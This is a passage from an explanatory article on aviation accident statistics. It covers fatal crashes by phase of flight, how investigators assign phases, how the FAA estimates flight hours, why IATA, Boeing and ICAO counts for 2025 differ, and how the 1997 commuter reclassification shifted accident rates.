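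Single crashes also account for most of the deaths in other phases. EgyptAir 804 accounts for 66 of the 68 deaths in cruise, and Boeing added it only recently, after an international study group changed its category from unknown to fire. All 71 deaths in descent came from one aircraft that ran out of fuel. Boeing still leaves out the Air India crash of June 2025, whose cause remains officially undetermined. It happened shortly after takeoff and killed 241 people on board. Including it would raise the combined share of deaths in takeoff and initial climb from 17% to 32%, ahead of climb at 26%.

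Counts of deaths on board also leave out people outside the aircraft. In November 2025, a UPS cargo jet crashed after an engine separated on takeoff from Louisville, killing three people on board and eleven on the ground. The two fatal accidents that Boeing places in taxiing and parking killed nobody on board.

### A short flight and a long one

Takeoff and landing happen once per flight, whatever its length, but cruise risk grows with time in the air. A simple model is

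risk per flight = a + bt

where a is the risk of all the phases outside cruise, b is the risk per hour of cruise and t is the number of cruise hours.

If the total risk of Boeing's 1.5-hour flight is 100, the 51 minutes of cruise contribute 10, because about 10% of fatal accidents happen during cruise. The risk outside cruise, a, is therefore 90, and the risk per hour of cruise, b, is about 11.7. A 10-hour flight spends the same 39 minutes outside cruise and has about 9.4 hours of cruise.

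| | 1.5-hour flight | 10-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| Risk outside cruise | 90 | 90 |
| Risk in cruise | 10 | 109 |
| Risk per flight | 100 | 199 |
| Risk per hour | 67 | 20 |

The long flight looks more than three times as safe as the short one per hour, but it is about twice as risky per trip because the passenger goes through the same takeoff and landing and spends many more hours in cruise.

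The model assumes that an hour of cruise is equally risky on short and long flights, that a long-haul jet takes no longer to climb or descend than a short-haul one, and that Boeing's 1.5-hour flight is typical. If the typical flight lasts 2.4 hours instead, the same three cruise accidents are spread over twice as much cruise time, and the 10-hour flight is only 1.5 times as risky per trip. The absolute risk is small in either case, since Boeing's regional counts and rates imply about 285 million departures over the decade, or one fatal accident in about 9 million flights.

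In the model, two 5-hour flights have a combined risk of about 282, against 199 for one 10-hour flight, so a stopover adds about 40% to the risk. The increase comes from the second takeoff and landing, which a rate per hour would not show.

For these reasons, airline bodies generally prefer rates per departure. Boeing says it uses them because accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight hours, miles or the number of aircraft in service. EASA also gives its rates for large commercial aeroplanes per million departures. If a fleet switched to longer flights, its accident rate per hour would fall even if takeoffs and landings were no safer. An AI agent's failure rate per step could fall in the same way if its tasks grew longer but the risk stayed concentrated in a few steps.

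### General aviation

Private pilots have more accidents during landing than in any other phase, but very few of these accidents are fatal. AOPA's *McSpadden Report* counts 929 accidents in non-commercial aeroplanes in 2023, 156 of them fatal. General Aviation News' *GA accidents down, flight hours up* (2025) lists 329 accidents during landing, 223 in takeoff and climb, 163 en route, 111 in descent and approach, and 64 in manoeuvring, a phase that includes low-level flying, aerobatics and practice exercises.

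Two of the landing accidents (0.6%) were fatal, according to AVweb's *GA Accident Rates Fall, Flights Increase*. Of the 64 manoeuvring accidents, 28 (44%) were fatal. Flying's *McSpadden Report Shows Decline in General Aviation Accidents for 2023* lists 68 manoeuvring accidents, possibly because AOPA updates its data every 30 days. The higher count would lower the fatal share to 41%.

The NTSB's *Annual Review of Aircraft Accident Data* gives an older and fuller breakdown, covering 1,601 general aviation aircraft involved in accidents in 2004. The last column repeats Boeing's figures for comparison.

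| Phase | General aviation, all accidents, 2004 | General aviation, fatal accidents, 2004 | Large jets, fatal accidents, 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or taxiing | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| Takeoff | 19% | 17% | 16% |
| Climb | 2% | 4% | 16% |
| Cruise | 15% | 26% | 10% |
| Manoeuvring or hovering | 13% | 29% | no such phase |
| Descent | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Approach | 10% | 16% | 13% |
| Go-around | 2% | 1% | no such phase |
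| Landing | 31% | 3% | 35% |

These shares imply that about 2% of the landing accidents and 43% of the manoeuvring accidents in 2004 were fatal, so the contrast was much the same two decades ago. The NTSB attributes this contrast to speed and height, since an aircraft that crashes from cruise or while manoeuvring usually hits harder. A light aircraft that runs off the side of a runway is already on the ground and slowing down. AOPA's *Landings* lists stalls, hard landings and loss of directional control as the usual landing problems, much more common than overruns and undershoots.

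Landing accounts for about a third of fatal accidents in large jets but only 3% in general aviation. Even so, airliners' landing accidents usually aren't fatal. Boeing lists 36 large-jet accidents in 2025, 16 of them in landing. Ten of the 16 were tail strikes, in which the rear of the fuselage hits the runway, and none caused injuries. Only one of the 16 was fatal. A cargo 747 left the runway in Hong Kong and hit a vehicle, killing two people in the vehicle. Landing's share is large mainly because airlines have so few fatal accidents in cruise and don't practise aerobatics or fly at low level to spray crops.

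Takeoff is harder to rank in general aviation. Plane & Pilot's *General Aviation Safety Trends* calls it the most dangerous phase, based on 2018 data in which takeoff had a third as many accidents as landing, but each was more than 20 times as likely to be fatal. Going by the 2004 shares, takeoff accidents were only about eight times as likely to be fatal as landing accidents, and manoeuvring accidents were even deadlier. Takeoff deserves more attention than its accident count suggests, but whether it is the most dangerous phase depends on the year and on how analysts group the phases.

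Boeing publishes the share of flight time that jets spend in each phase, but no one does so for general aviation, so its risk per minute in each phase can't be calculated. Time may be the wrong measure anyway, because a student can make several landings in an hour while a pilot travelling across the country makes one. In 2004, landing accounted for 52% of accidents on instructional flights, 31% on personal and business flights and 15% on crop-spraying flights. Among helicopters, the most common phase for accidents was manoeuvring, at 39%. An older EASA review puts landing at 45% of accidents and serious incidents for European general aviation aeroplanes.

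The landing share therefore depends partly on what aircraft are used for, and would probably rise if flying schools became busier. *Flying* reports that an instructor was on board in 97 of the 329 landing accidents in 2023. It also reports that landing accidents fell from 420 in 2016 to 329 in 2023, but working out how far the risk per landing fell would require the number of landings.

### How investigators choose the phase

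The NTSB now classifies each accident by the phase of flight in which the defining event occurred. Previously, it recorded up to six occurrences per accident in order, with a phase for each, and used the phase of the first occurrence in its summary statistics. It chose from 50 detailed phases, which it grouped into nine for publication.

In one 2004 accident, for example, a parachute opened as a skydiver was leaving an aeroplane and caught on the landing gear. The aeroplane went into an inverted spin. The pilot and the other skydivers jumped clear, but the trapped skydiver died when the aeroplane hit the ground. Investigators coded the first two occurrences in cruise and the last two in uncontrolled descent, so the accident counted under cruise. Four-fifths of the accident aircraft that year had at least two occurrences, so the choice of rule could affect much of the data.

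The rule for assigning accidents to a phase of flight changed in 2008, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Commuter Air Carrier Fatal Accidents by Defining Event of Operation*. Suppose an engine fails in cruise and the pilot glides towards a field but stalls on the way down. The old rule assigns the accident to cruise. The new rule assigns it to cruise if investigators choose the engine failure as the defining event, and to approach if they choose the stall.

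The share of accidents in a phase can therefore change between 2007 and 2009 without any change in how people fly. Neither rule identifies the cause of an accident. The aircraft that ran out of fuel is counted under descent in Boeing's data, although its crew had set out with too little fuel for the trip.

Some of the phase assignments in Boeing's list for 2025 are also debatable. A 737 that hit swans while climbing near London appears under cruise. A 727 in Colombia whose landing gear failed after takeoff appears under landing, though the old NTSB rule would probably have placed it in an earlier phase. Two doubtful cases among 36 don't matter much in the worldwide total, but they would in a table with only a few accidents.

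### Phases with one accident or none

Boeing also breaks down its phase table by region. For airlines from Eastern and Southern Africa, climb accounts for 100% of fatal accidents and 100% of deaths on board, because the region's only fatal accident in ten years, the Ethiopian Airlines crash, happened during climb. Statistically, one accident is compatible with a true share for climb of anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

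The table for Western and Central Africa contains only zeros because airlines there had no fatal accidents in large jets, but the region had by far the highest overall accident rate, 23.26 per million departures against 1.11 in North and Central America and the Caribbean. Its airlines made only about 0.5 million departures in the decade. By the 3/N rule, zero fatal accidents in that many departures is compatible with a true rate as high as 5.8 per million, more than 50 times the world rate.

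Even the larger regions have few accidents to compare. Asia-Pacific airlines and those of North and Central America and the Caribbean had eight fatal accidents each, so one accident changes a phase's share by 12.5 percentage points. Four of the eight in Asia-Pacific happened during landing, compared with one of the eight in the American region. If the true shares were equal, a gap at least that wide would still appear more than one time in four. Boeing also uses the same shares of flight time for each phase in every region, based on a 1.5-hour flight, regardless of how long flights there actually last.

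Splitting the data by year causes the same problem. *U.S. Air Carrier Fatal Accidents by First Phase of Operation* lists between zero and six fatal accidents a year from 1990 to 2010. Four of the six in 2001 are listed under cruise, because the table includes the hijackings of 11 September. Both accidents in 2004 are listed under approach, descent and landing, but only one accident from the next four years is.

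There were 58 fatal accidents over all 21 years, of which 19 began in taxiing, takeoff or climb and 11 in descent, approach or landing. Boeing's worldwide figures show the opposite pattern, with 12 and 16 in the same groups. The older US rule probably explains some of the difference, since it tends to assign accidents to the phase in which trouble began. The period and the airlines also differ, and the counts are small, so the general finding that fatal accidents cluster near the runway is better supported than any ranking of takeoff against landing.

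### How operators use phase data

Phase data help airlines and regulators decide where to apply rules, training and equipment. According to Boeing, most safety improvements in recent decades have focused on taxiing, climb, approach and landing. US airline rules, for example, forbid non-essential conversation between crew members while taxiing, taking off or landing, and in most other flying below 10,000 feet.

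The main procedure for landing is the stabilised approach. An airline sets a height, typically 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather, by which the aircraft must be on the correct path, at the right speed and fully configured to land. If it isn't, the crew must abandon the approach and climb away, which is called a go-around. The rule applies before the landing phase begins because a crew that reaches the runway too high or too fast has few good options. Private pilots get the same advice. GAJSC, the US general aviation safety committee, recommends a 2019 NTSB safety alert on stabilised approaches.

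Manufacturers have also added equipment to reduce runway overruns. Airbus, for example, offers a system that compares the aircraft's energy with the runway available and warns the crew if they are likely to run off the end. In 2025, 18% of the worldwide fleet had the system. Airbus expects such warnings to reduce overruns, but it sells the system, and a forecast is weaker evidence than a comparison of similar aircraft with and without the system.

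Fatal accidents are too rare to show quickly whether any of these measures works. Large jets had eleven fatal landing accidents in ten years. If a new procedure halved the risk, there would be five or six on average in the next ten years, and the drop would be statistically clear only about half the time. Airlines therefore also search recorded flight data for unstable approaches and hard landings, which are common enough to count every month.

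In general aviation, the best phase of flight for a safety programme to target depends on whether the goal is to reduce all accidents or fatal ones. In 2023, landing accounted for 35% of non-commercial aeroplane accidents (329) but only 1% of fatal ones, while manoeuvring accounted for 7% of accidents (64) and 18% of fatal ones.

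## How exposure data and definitions change the rate

An accident rate depends on safety, but also on how someone measured the amount of flying and what they counted as an accident. For most US flying outside the airlines, operators don't have to report their hours, so the FAA estimates them.

### Where the hours come from

Airlines and commuter carriers must report their activity to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. The bureau combines their reports, so the FAA has to separate the commuter hours before anyone can calculate a commuter rate. Most on-demand operators and all private owners do not have to report. Their hours come from the General Aviation and Part 135 Activity Survey, a voluntary questionnaire that the FAA has run since 1978. *FAA seeks responses for 2024 General Aviation Survey* (2025), a notice from the helicopter trade association Vertical Aviation International, calls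 the survey the only source of information on general aviation hours.

According to the *Methodology for the 2023 General Aviation and Part 135 Activity Survey*, the FAA began its estimates with its register of 293,465 civil aircraft and removed airliners, drones, wrecks and aircraft with lapsed registrations, which left 274,666. It grouped the remaining aircraft by type, region, whether they flew under a Part 135 certificate and whether they were less than about five years old.

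The FAA surveys every aircraft in the groups it considers especially important: turbine aircraft, helicopters, on-demand aircraft, special light-sport aircraft, new aircraft and those registered in Alaska, 62,216 in all. It chose another 22,846 from the rest, which are mostly piston aeroplanes. Owners gave usable answers for 31,120 of the 85,062 aircraft, a response rate of 37.1%.

Each answer then receives a weight:

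weight = (aircraft in group ÷ aircraft sampled) × (aircraft sampled ÷ aircraft with an answer)

The number sampled cancels out, so the weight is the number of aircraft in the group divided by the number with an answer. The register had 113,771 single-engine piston aeroplanes with four or more seats, and owners answered for 6,130 of them, so each answer represents about 19 aircraft on average. The FAA surveyed all 17,389 jets but received answers for only 31% of them, so each answer still represents about three jets.

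The FAA publishes a standard error with every estimate. For example, small twin-engine piston aeroplanes flew an estimated 1.13 million hours in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.23 million. That interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for the possibility that owners who respond fly more or less than those who don't.

The weighting assumes that the two kinds of owner in each group fly equally. If r is the response rate, and aircraft without an answer fly k times as much as those with one, then

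true hours ÷ estimated hours = r + (1 − r)k

If k were 0.8, an invented value, then with a response rate of 0.371 the true hours would be 87% of the estimate. General aviation would have flown about 24.8 million hours in 2023 instead of 28.4 million, and its fatal accident rate would be 0.75 per 100,000 hours instead of 0.65. If k were 1.2, the rate would be 0.58. A bias that stayed the same every year wouldn't affect the trend, but it would distort comparisons with the airlines, whose hours come from mandatory reports.

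The FAA used to test this assumption by telephoning owners who hadn't answered the survey. It did this for the first few surveys and again from 1997 to 1999, and used the 1999 calls to adjust its estimates of hours, but stopped calling in 2000.

Some known errors have a predictable direction. Owners of aircraft scrapped years ago are less likely to receive or return a questionnaire, which the FAA warns would lead it to remove too few of these aircraft from its totals. The estimated hours would be too high and the accident rate too low. The problem could grow because a 2023 rule change extended registrations from three years to seven, so disused aircraft may stay on the register longer. In the other direction, the survey misses some government flying because three federal agencies supplied only partial data for 2023.

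The FAA lists no changes to the sample design or population definition after 2012, so a redesign doesn't explain the steep rise in estimated general aviation hours between 2014 and 2023. A change in who responded could still explain some or all of it.

The survey has also had gaps and revisions. The FAA discovered in 2002 that it had been underestimating on-demand hours, according to a 2003 NTSB letter, and issued adjusted figures for 1992 to 2000. Accident rates calculated from the old hours had been too high. The FAA never published the 2011 survey, and its *General Aviation and Part 135 Activity Surveys* page refers users to the agency's forecasts for that year. Darby, working from preliminary data, reported that the on-demand fatal accident rate rose from 0.19 to 0.48 in 2011. The NTSB's later chart of on-demand rates leaves 2011 blank for lack of data.

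### One year of air ambulance flying, two rates

Helicopter air ambulances are the one large group of on-demand operators with both kinds of data. Congress ordered them in 2012 to report their activity, and the FAA began collecting the reports in 2015. The FAA also continues to estimate their hours from its survey. According to the NTSB, these operators had 11 accidents in 2022. On the mandatory reports, the rate is

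11 ÷ 518,251 × 100,000 = 2.1 accidents per 100,000 hours

On the survey, it is

11 ÷ 679,997 × 100,000 = 1.6 accidents per 100,000 hours

The survey has 31% more hours than the operators reported. In 2021 the gap was about 40%, with 703,464 hours in the survey and 500,691 in the reports, so that year's five accidents gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 hours using the survey or 1.0 using the reports. Between 2021 and 2022, hours rose by 3.5% in the operators' reports but fell by 3.3% in the survey.

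The NTSB thinks the error could be in the survey, the mandatory reports or both. Sampling can't be the cause, because the FAA surveys every helicopter, but non-response might be. The FAA weights responses by aircraft type, region, age and Part 135 status, but not by the work the helicopter does. If ambulance companies respond more often than other on-demand helicopter operators, the estimates will count some of the non-respondents' flying as ambulance flying. Operators could also be under-reporting, or the two systems could cover slightly different flights.

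Chance adds more uncertainty to a single year's rate than the choice of source does. With only 11 accidents, the 95% confidence interval around the rate of 2.1 runs from 1.1 to 3.8. Combining more years of data reduces chance variation but doesn't correct a consistent error in the flight hours.

The survey-based 1.6 is the fairer figure for comparing air ambulances with on-demand flying as a whole, because the on-demand average also uses survey hours. Dividing one group's accidents by reported hours and the other's by estimated hours could show a difference in risk where none exists. For air ambulances alone, operators' own records seem the better source.

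### Groups with no rate

Some kinds of operator have no accident rate because nobody knows how many hours they fly. About 30% of Part 135 certificate holders have only one pilot or one authorised captain, and they receive the least regulatory oversight. The FAA's survey doesn't identify them, so their hours are counted only as part of the on-demand total.

Accidents involving single-pilot or single-captain operators were also hard to count. Until June 2024 the NTSB's database had no searchable field for this type of operator, so NTSB staff had to go through each investigation's documents looking for signs such as a training programme or a second captain. Of the 576 accidents they reviewed, they found five (less than 1%) that probably involved these operators, but they couldn't classify every case with certainty.

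Five accidents could mean a low rate or a fairly high one, depending on how many hours the operators flew. If 550 such operators had been in business throughout the 13 years of the review and each had flown 400 hours a year, the rate would have been 0.17 accidents per 100,000 hours. At 100 hours a year, it would have been 0.70. Both figures for hours are guesses.

The NTSB has been asking for better data since 1972, when it studied what was then called the air taxi industry and found that the available data on flight hours didn't allow a meaningful comparison between the industry's segments. The board's main requests and its verdicts on the responses are below.

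| Year | What the NTSB asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Reports of hours, miles and departures from commuter and other air taxi operators | Closed in 1976 as no longer applicable |
| 1974 | Yearly figures for commercial operators' hours, miles and departures | Closed in 1975, response unacceptable |
| 1995 | A database of air tour operators that would allow accident rates | Closed in 1999, response unacceptable |
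| 2001 | Independent checks on estimates of non-airline hours | Closed in 2013, response acceptable |
| 2001 | A survey form that separates the purpose of a flight from the activity | Closed in 2011, response acceptable |
| 2003 | Yearly reports of hours and departures from on-demand operators | Closed in 2011, response unacceptable |
| 2005 | An unbiased way of estimating on-demand activity | Closed in 2011, response acceptable |
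| 2024 | One unbiased method for all Part 135 operators, with separate figures for each type (A-24-19) | Current status unclear |

The FAA has generally agreed to improve its survey but declined to make reporting compulsory. According to a 2005 NTSB letter, the FAA had accepted the need for improvements and, by January 2002, had spent a year identifying them. On compulsory reporting, the FAA replied that it needed to consult others and weigh the costs and benefits, but it never told the NTSB the outcome. The NTSB argues that compulsory reporting would be a small burden because on-demand operators already have to keep the necessary records.

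The NTSB still prefers compulsory reports, but Recommendation A-24-19 also allows a better survey or some other method, provided that the figures distinguish single-pilot businesses from larger ones. No public record of an FAA reply is readily available.

Canada has the same problem. In November 2019, after reviewing 15 years of accidents, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada called for the collection of activity data specific to air taxis (*TSB Recommendation A19-05*, 2026). In March 2026 it rated the latest response unsatisfactory, and the file is now dormant.

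### Hours or departures

Even with accurate data, the unit can change a comparison, as it does for commuter carriers and scheduled airlines in 2011. The underlying figures from Darby are:

| 2011 | Accidents per 100,000 departures | Accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled airlines | 0.314 | 0.162 |
| Commuter carriers | 0.714 | 1.303 |
| Ratio | 2.3 | 8.0 |

Dividing the rate per departure by the rate per hour gives the average length of a flight:

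Airlines: 0.314 ÷ 0.162 ≈ 1.94 hours

Commuters: 0.714 ÷ 1.303 ≈ 0.55 hours, or 33 minutes

Airline flights lasted about 3.5 times as long as commuter flights, which explains why the ratio of commuter to airline accident rates is 8 when measured by flight hour and 2.3 when measured by flight. A commuter aircraft takes off and lands almost twice per flight hour, and an airliner about once every two hours. Since accidents cluster around takeoff and landing, an hourly rate makes short flights look worse than a per-flight rate does.

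The rate per departure is the better guide for a passenger choosing between one commuter flight and one airline flight, while the hourly rate is more relevant to a pilot who will fly 800 hours a year in either job. With either unit, the small number of commuter accidents makes the ratio between the two rates unstable. Based on the per-departure rates in *Nothing Doing* (Darby, 2011), the commuter rate was 3.7 times the airline rate in 2010 and about 1.4 times in 2009. Commuter carriers had six accidents in 2010 and four in 2011, so a couple of accidents can change the ratio nearly as much as the choice of unit does.

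NTSB statistics don't include departures for on-demand flying, so they only allow an accident rate per flight hour. That rate is six to seven times the airlines', but the ratio per flight is unknown. If on-demand flights are shorter on average than airline flights, the gap per flight is smaller than the gap per hour. The FAA asks aircraft owners how many landings they made, so a rate per landing may be possible for on-demand and general aviation. Those figures would need careful handling, because the FAA had to fill in 13% of the answers using data from similar aircraft.

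### Three counts of the same year

For 2025, ICAO counted far more accidents than IATA or Boeing, but about as many deaths as IATA. Boeing counted far fewer deaths than either.

| 2025 | IATA | Boeing | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 51 | 36 | 85 |
| Fatal accidents | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Deaths | 394 on board | 67 on board, 16 others | 387, including people on the ground |
| Flights (millions) | 38.7 | 33.1 | about 38 |
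| Accidents per million flights | 1.32 | 1.09 | 2.2 |
| Aircraft | Commercial jets and turboprops of at least 5,700 kg | Commercial jets above 27,216 kg | Aeroplanes above 5,700 kg on scheduled commercial flights |
| Air India crash | Included | Excluded | Included |

Most of the gap in deaths between IATA and Boeing comes from the crash of Air India flight 171, which killed 241 people on board. Another 86 deaths separate the two counts, and these appear to come from turboprops, which Boeing leaves out. IATA lists four fatal jet accidents, which matches Boeing's three plus Air India, and four fatal turboprop accidents. The full sum is

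67 + 241 + 86 = 394

IATA and Boeing each count 36 jet accidents (IATA's total of 51 also includes 15 turboprops), but the two lists of jets can't be the same. Boeing's list includes five events in which someone was seriously injured but the aircraft wasn't damaged. In two of them, the crew was responding to a collision-avoidance alert in cruise. IATA's published criteria cover severe damage and deaths, not injuries alone, so these five should not be on its list. IATA must then have about five jet accidents that Boeing lacks. One is the Air India accident, and others may involve regional jets below Boeing's weight limit or jets built in Russia or China. Boeing excludes Russian and Chinese models because it has no reliable data on how much they fly.

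The organisations also use different criteria for damage. IATA requires repairs that cost more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower, unless the aircraft is a total loss. It hasn't raised the $1 million threshold for inflation since 2005, so less serious damage now qualifies. IATA points out that its long-term figures therefore understate the improvement in safety. Boeing considers whether the damage affected the aircraft's strength, performance or handling, rather than the cost of repairs, and excludes damage if repairs allow the aircraft to fly to a maintenance base within 48 hours. Unlike the NTSB, it can count damage to landing gear.

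The treatment of injuries makes an even larger difference. ICAO and the NTSB count a serious injury in turbulence as an accident, but Boeing doesn't. Boeing's rules also exclude non-fatal injuries to people outside the aircraft, although its 2025 list includes a serious jet-blast injury to a person on the ground at Santa Barbara. IATA's criteria would exclude the 160 US airline accidents from 2009 to 2018 that involved a serious injury but no substantial damage, which would cut the airline accident rate by more than half. ICAO's count is higher even though it covers only scheduled flights, probably mostly because it includes more types of injury and damage.

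The death tolls from IATA and ICAO are similar by coincidence. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that ICAO's 387 deaths include 260 from the Air India crash, 19 of them people on the ground. IATA's 394 excludes people on the ground but includes unscheduled flights.

Whether 2025 was a better year than 2024 depends on what is counted and by whom. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four in ICAO's figures but rose from seven to eight in IATA's. ICAO's fatal accident rate fell by 60%, but its rate of deaths per billion passengers rose by 20%, from 65 to 78. IATA also calculates a fatality risk by adding up the share of people killed on each flight, so a large aircraft counts no more than a small one. That risk nearly tripled, from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights.

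#### The Air India exclusion

Boeing leaves out any event whose cause an international study group has classed as unknown, until the official investigation settles it. When Boeing published its 2025 figures in April 2026, Air India 171 was in that class, and the investigation was still under way in July. Including the crash would have these effects:

| Boeing's figures | As published | With Air India 171 |
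|---|---|---|
| Deaths on board, 2025 | 67 | 308 |
| Fatal accidents per million departures, 2025 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Deaths on board, 2016–2025 | 1,115 | 1,356 |

The aircraft was a Boeing 787, but Boeing's table of accidents by model shows no 787 destroyed in an accident. A reader comparing models using that table alone would not learn of the crash.

Boeing says the rule is in line with the industry's work on high-risk categories of accident. The rule makes some sense for a chart of causes, where an unexplained crash has no obvious place, although a row for unexplained accidents would solve that problem. It makes less sense for a total, because a crash with an unknown cause still happened. The rule also tends to make recent years look safer than they were, because their investigations are the least likely to be complete. EgyptAir 804, which crashed in 2016, was missing from Boeing's figures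 for years.

#### Deliberate acts

Deliberate acts are more commonly excluded. The NTSB leaves them out of its rates but not its counts, while Boeing leaves hijacking, sabotage and military action out of both. Under the NTSB's rule, the US airlines' fatal accident rate for 2001 would omit the four hijackings of 11 September and be a third of the rate with them included.

It makes sense to separate accidents from deliberate acts because they need different preventive measures. Better pilot training, for example, does little to prevent a hijacking. But the resulting rate covers only accidental harm, so anyone who wants the chance of dying on a flight from any cause has to add the deliberate acts back.

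### What a published rate should state

Two rates are comparable only if they cover similar operations, count the same events, use the same unit and measure exposure the same way. A reader can check this only if the publisher supplies the details. The table below lists these details, with the 2022 air ambulance rate of 2.1 as an example.

| Detail | Air ambulance example |
|---|---|
| Operations and aircraft covered | US helicopter air ambulances under Part 135 |
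| Event and definition | Accidents, fatal or not, under the US legal definition |
| Number of events | 11 |
| Amount and unit of exposure | 518,251 flight hours |
| Source of the exposure data | Operators' mandatory reports; the voluntary survey gives 679,997 hours |
| Period and date of publication | Calendar year 2022, published in September 2023 |
| Exclusions | Deliberate acts, if the rate follows the NTSB's rule |
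| Statistical uncertainty | 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 3.8 per 100,000 hours |
| Changes that break the series | The 2014 rule that put more medical flights under Part 135; for commuter carriers, the 1997 change that moved their larger aircraft to Part 121 |

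## Why accident rates differ between types of operation

US airlines follow the strictest operating rules in civil aviation and have the lowest accident rates, while private pilots follow the loosest rules and have the highest rates. The rules probably explain part of the gap, but airlines also fly better-equipped aircraft, hire more experienced pilots and use airports with long runways and good weather reports. These factors tend to occur together, so accident rates by category don't show how much each one contributes. The best available evidence comes from a 1997 rule change and from comparisons in which either the rules or the kind of flying stayed roughly the same.

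### What each set of rules requires

The biggest everyday difference is who decides whether a flight may leave. On a scheduled airline flight, the captain shares that responsibility with a dispatcher, who helps plan the flight, monitors its progress and can cancel it. Dispatchers need an FAA certificate, which requires at least 200 hours of approved training or equivalent experience and can be suspended by the agency. Part 135 lets each company choose how to make this decision, according to the NTSB, and at many companies the pilot decides alone.

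Two other requirements apply to the company as a whole. A safety management system is a formal process for finding hazards, reducing the risks and checking that the remedies work. Flight-data monitoring is the routine analysis of recordings from ordinary flights to catch unsafe habits before they cause an accident.

| | Part 121, scheduled airlines | Part 135 | Part 91, private flying |
|---|---|---|---|
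| Decision to fly | Captain and certificated dispatcher together | Company's choice of method; air ambulance operators with 10 or more helicopters need an operations control centre | Pilot alone |
| Crew | At least two pilots, normally with 1,500 hours each; retirement at 65 | One pilot in many smaller aircraft; captains need at least 500 hours for visual flying and 1,200 for instrument flying, and an airline certificate for passenger jets | One pilot in most light aircraft; a private licence takes at least 40 hours |
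| Training | Approved programmes and regular checks for pilots and dispatchers | Approved programmes for pilots, except at one-pilot companies; each company sets the training for its flight coordinators | A flight review every two years |
| Safety management system | Compulsory since 2018 | Compulsory from May 2027, with exceptions for the smallest operators | Generally none |
| Flight-data monitoring | Voluntary, but common at large airlines | Voluntary | Voluntary |
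| Written record of the aircraft's load | Compulsory | Compulsory for multi-engine aircraft only | None |

Part 135 operators have until 28 May 2027 to adopt safety management systems, according to Business Jet Traveler's *NTSB Probes Top Safety Concerns in Part 135*, so that gap with airlines is closing. The gap in dispatching may widen, because the FAA's *Prohibition of Remote Dispatching* (2026) proposes to require airlines to dispatch flights from designated centres except in emergencies, while Part 135 operators still need no dispatcher.

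In 2024 the NTSB recommended requiring dispatchers at every Part 135 operator except those with a single pilot or captain. It had found 12 accidents in which companies had controlled or tracked their flights poorly, and 45 people died in them. In one of these accidents, an air ambulance aeroplane ran out of fuel near Riverwoods, Illinois, in 2011. The company president, who was also the director of operations, approved all departures himself but didn't review the fuel log.

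The NTSB also found five accidents with loading problems in single-engine aircraft. Together these 17 accidents are 3% of the 576 it reviewed, so preventing all of them would have left the on-demand accident rate about six times the airlines'. Preventing them could have had a larger effect on fatal accidents, removing up to 17 of 116, or 15%. The true numbers may be higher, because investigators of a minor accident may not look closely at how the company released the flight.

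A requirement for shared decisions also has to work in practice. In November 2013 a commuter aeroplane hit the ground at night near Saint Mary's, Alaska, killing four people. The operator had about 80 flight coordinators, and its procedures told them to discuss each flight's risks with the pilot. The two coordinators assigned to this flight did not do so, and the company had not trained either of them in its risk assessment programme. FAA inspectors had repeatedly noted such failings but had not made the company correct them.

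The FAA has found that law enforcement and air ambulance operators whose pilots share the decision to fly have significantly better safety records than comparable operators whose pilots don't. That supports the NTSB's recommendation, but a company that chooses to pay for a second opinion on every flight may also train its pilots better and replace worn equipment sooner, which could explain some of the difference.

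Cost is the main objection to requiring a dispatcher for every flight. Sean Mulholland, a former safety director at a large air ambulance company, told Business Jet Traveler that smaller, simpler operators could not afford it. He would set a threshold based on fleet size, type of operation and risk. Jessie Naor, a former charter company president, favours a compulsory second opinion because crews face pressure from clients and from the wish to get home. She thinks small companies could share dispatchers or use another experienced pilot.

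### The reclassification of 1997

On 20 March 1997, the FAA moved scheduled flights in aircraft with 10 to 30 seats from Part 135 to Part 121, leaving only aircraft with fewer than 10 seats in the commuter category. The commuter accident rate then rose steeply. The 1999 column on the left comes from the first edition of the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Commuter Air Carrier Safety Data*, and the other columns come from the revised edition.

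| Commuter carriers | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999, preliminary | 1999, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 11 | 16 | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Miles flown (millions) | 591 | 246 | 51 | 42 | 52 |
| Departures (thousands) | 3,515 | 1,394 | 707 | 530 | 672 |
| Accidents per 100 million miles | 1.86 | 6.50 | 15.76 | 30.95 | 24.81 |
| Accidents per 100,000 departures | 0.31 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 2.45 | 1.93 |
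| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 0.40 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 4.83 | 3.79 |

On the preliminary figures, the rate per mile rose almost seventeenfold in three years, mostly because the number of miles fell by 93%. Accidents rose only from 11 to 13. The bureau later raised its estimate of miles for 1999, which cut that year's rate by a fifth. It also lowered the 1997 estimate slightly, which raised that year's rate from 6.37 to 6.50.

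The accident rate per mile exaggerates the increase because the aircraft that stayed in the commuter category made shorter trips. The average commuter flight covered 168 miles in 1996 and 77 miles in 1999. The accident rate per departure rose about sixfold, according to the revised figures.

Nearly all the flights that left the commuter category moved to the airline category, Part 121. Between 1996 and 1998, commuter departures fell by 2.81 million and Part 121 departures rose by 2.75 million, according to the revised edition of the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*. The airline accident rate rose only slightly, from 0.450 per 100,000 departures in 1996 to 0.475 in 1997. The first edition gives 0.46 and 0.48 for those years.

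The airline rate rose by 6% per departure but by 15% per hour and 16% per mile, because the newly added flights were short. The larger commuter aircraft were not obviously worse than airliners per flight. In 1996 the whole commuter category had 0.31 accidents per 100,000 departures, against the airlines' 0.45. Later commuter rates look much worse than the airlines', but they cover only the small aircraft that remained in the category.

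Adding the two categories together removes the effect of moving flights between them. The comparison below leaves out 1997 because the definition changed 78 days into the year.

| Commuters and Part 121 airlines | 1994–1996 | 1998–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Commuter departures (millions) | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| Airline departures (millions) | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| Commuter accidents | 33 | 33 |
| Airline accidents | 96 | 157 |
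| Combined accidents per 100,000 departures | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Combined fatal accidents | 18 | 12 |

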